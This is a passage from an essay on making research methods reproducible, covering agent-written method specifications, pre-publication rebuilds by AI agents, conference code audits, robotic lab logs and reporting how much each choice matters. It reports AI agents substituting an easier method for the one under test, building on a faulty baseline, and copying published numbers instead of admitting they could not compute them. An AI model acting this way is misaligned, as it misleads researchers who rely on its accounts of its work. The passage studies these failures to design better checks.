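which means exactly one capital letter from A to D. Another field names accuracy as the measure. A paper that reports only "accuracy on MMLU" doesn't settle whether "B, because the others are false" is a valid answer. Under this pattern it isn't, but the authors would still have to state whether the program should extract the B or mark the reply wrong.

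Benjelloun and colleagues had an AI agent write such files for five papers, then had an agent program each paper's evaluation from either the file or the full paper. The programming agent implemented 97.1 per cent of the measures correctly from the files and 90 per cent from the papers. The whole difference came from one paper on brain scans, partly because the agent sometimes stopped early when it read the full text.

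The agent wrote the files from the papers, so the files could not supply details that the papers had omitted. The comparison suggests that a compact description is easier to follow, but it does not show that the format supplies missing details. Authors would have to add those from their own code and records. Benjelloun and colleagues suggest that experiment-tracking software could do some of this automatically.

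### Rebuilding the method before publication

A template covers only the choices its designers thought of. Someone writing the program will run into others, and Hughes (2026), in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, observes that replication typically reveals underspecified details. Authors could therefore ask a person or an AI agent to rebuild the method from a draft, without the code, and report every guess. For each guess, the authors would either add the missing detail or show that the choice makes no difference.

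Much of this check doesn't require running the full experiment, because a programmer has to make most of the choices while writing the code. If a model takes weeks to train, an agent could list its guesses about the model without training it.

The harder problem is that an implementer may guess without noticing. Language models miss most gaps when they only read a description, so the authors should also compare the finished program with their own code. Some differences will be the agent's errors rather than gaps in the paper. In the study by Salunkhe and colleagues, one agent replaced the method it was meant to test with another that was "the cleanest to implement". Another agent rebuilt a paper's baseline, scored 54 per cent where the paper reported 61, and kept building on it. If the agent had to match a known baseline first, the authors would catch the second kind of error before they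 started looking for a gap in their text.

The agent shouldn't see the results. When Alizadeh and colleagues gave agents the published papers as well as the code, Claude Code's overall score rose slightly, from 93.4 to 94.5 per cent. But its score on the ten impossible tasks fell from 100 to 63 per cent, because it tended to copy a number from the paper instead of reporting that it could not calculate one.

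Papers may also become clear only to the models that check them, because copies of one model tend to read an ambiguous word the same way, as the Codex agents did with "volume" in Gao and Xiao's trading study. Authors can reduce this risk by having models from several companies and a researcher from a neighbouring field check the paper. They should also treat a gap as closed only when the text contains the answer, even if the agents agree.

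Several conferences have tried related checks, but these mostly start from the authors' code or take place after acceptance. Dong and colleagues audited the code of 36 papers accepted by the STAI-X 2026 conference, which would not publish a paper until its authors had resolved any problems. The audit raised 20 issues in ten papers, including 14 that involved missing code, and the authors and reviewers resolved all 20. Limits on time and computing prevented a full check of 68 of the 133 results. Repeat audits of the ten papers typically took about 40 minutes each but weren't fully consistent. In three rounds, the agents decided that 22, 25 and 21 of the same 39 results needed action.

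A much larger effort followed the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* describes its aim as having coding agents reproduce the main claims of every paper, including those without code. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* reports that 1,221 participants examined 2,226 papers in 19 days and fully reproduced 266. Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers. Some of these conflicts may come from unclear text, but missing materials and small-scale tests could also explain them. Dong and colleagues report that the organisers withdrew one accusation of error after discovering that the reproduction had compared running times in different units.

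NeurIPS now has an official reproducibility track, which accepted 16 papers for December 2026, according to the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge's *MLRC 2026* (2026). The track publishes studies of earlier work and does not check new submissions.

Cost is a reason to limit such checks to accepted papers or leave them to the authors. The AAAI conference received more than 30,000 submissions for 2026, according to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026). If rebuilding a method cost $50 per paper, checking every submission would cost more than $1.5 million, not including pay for the people who examine the reports.

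### Records from robotic laboratories

Robots can keep a more complete record of an experiment than people usually do. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, describes Adam, a robotic system that formed hypotheses about yeast genes, chose and ran experiments to test them, and interpreted the results. A robot needs an explicit command for every step, so software can save each command with its time and settings, even when an attempt fails.

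Such a record could capture details that nobody thought important. If robots had prepared the breast tissue in the two laboratories that disagreed, their logs would have shown that one laboratory stirred it and the other rocked it. The laboratories might then have found the difference in an afternoon instead of a year.

But an automatic log may record what a machine was told to do rather than what it did. A robot told to add 50 microlitres of liquid may log 50 even if a partly blocked tip delivers 40, unless another instrument weighs the liquid. The log also omits the reasons for choosing a setting and anything that people did by hand before loading the samples. In the earlier notation y(c, s), automatic records can capture much of the procedure c but only the parts of the state s that sensors measure. They can also contain millions of entries, with nothing to indicate which matter.

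### Reporting how much each choice matters

No paper can specify everything, because authors can't list details they haven't noticed. Another common objection, that trying to specify everything would bury the paper's argument, is less serious. The 25 or so open choices in a typical simulation would fit on a single page of an appendix at one line each, though readers would still not know which of them to worry about.

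Authors could instead highlight the choices that change the result and report by how much. If c is the authors' implementation, the effect of choice j is

Δⱼ = y(c with choice j changed) − y(c).

For the invented sleep paper, one sentence would be enough: "Applying the exclusion rule to all participants together, instead of within each group, reduces the difference from 200 to 170 milliseconds." A reader who gets 170 then knows why, and every reader learns that the authors applied the rule within each group.

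Changing one choice at a time keeps the number of analyses small, but authors should also test a few combinations in case some choices interact. Authors can test only the choices they know about, but someone who rebuilds the method from the draft can point out others.

Authors only need to state definitions and units, not test how much the result would change if a reader misread them. For example, they can label the axis of a dark-matter plot so that readers don't mistake g² for g. When one run takes months or uses rare samples, authors may only be able to test a smaller version or state which choices they suspect matter.

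### Results that need an exact recipe

A result that survives reasonable changes in method is usually stronger evidence than one that appears only under an exact recipe. Suppose there is no real effect, and researchers try twelve independent analyses, each with a 5 per cent chance of finding one by accident. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46 per cent.

If researchers analyze the same data in twelve ways, one analysis may show an effect by luck. If they publish only that analysis, a perfect description of it will let everyone reproduce a false result. An effect that appears in all twelve is much harder to explain by luck, although analyses of the same data are never fully independent. It is also more useful to the next researcher, who will probably have different software, samples or equipment.

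A claim that something is possible can be convincing even when the result depends on an exact recipe. The high quality factor of sapphire depended on one, but it was still convincing because few mistakes could have produced it. In such cases the recipe is a large part of the paper's contribution, so the paper should describe it as fully as possible.

A result can also hold across many variations because they all share the same flaw. For instance, changing the length of the Berkeley water simulations would not have exposed their faulty starting velocities.
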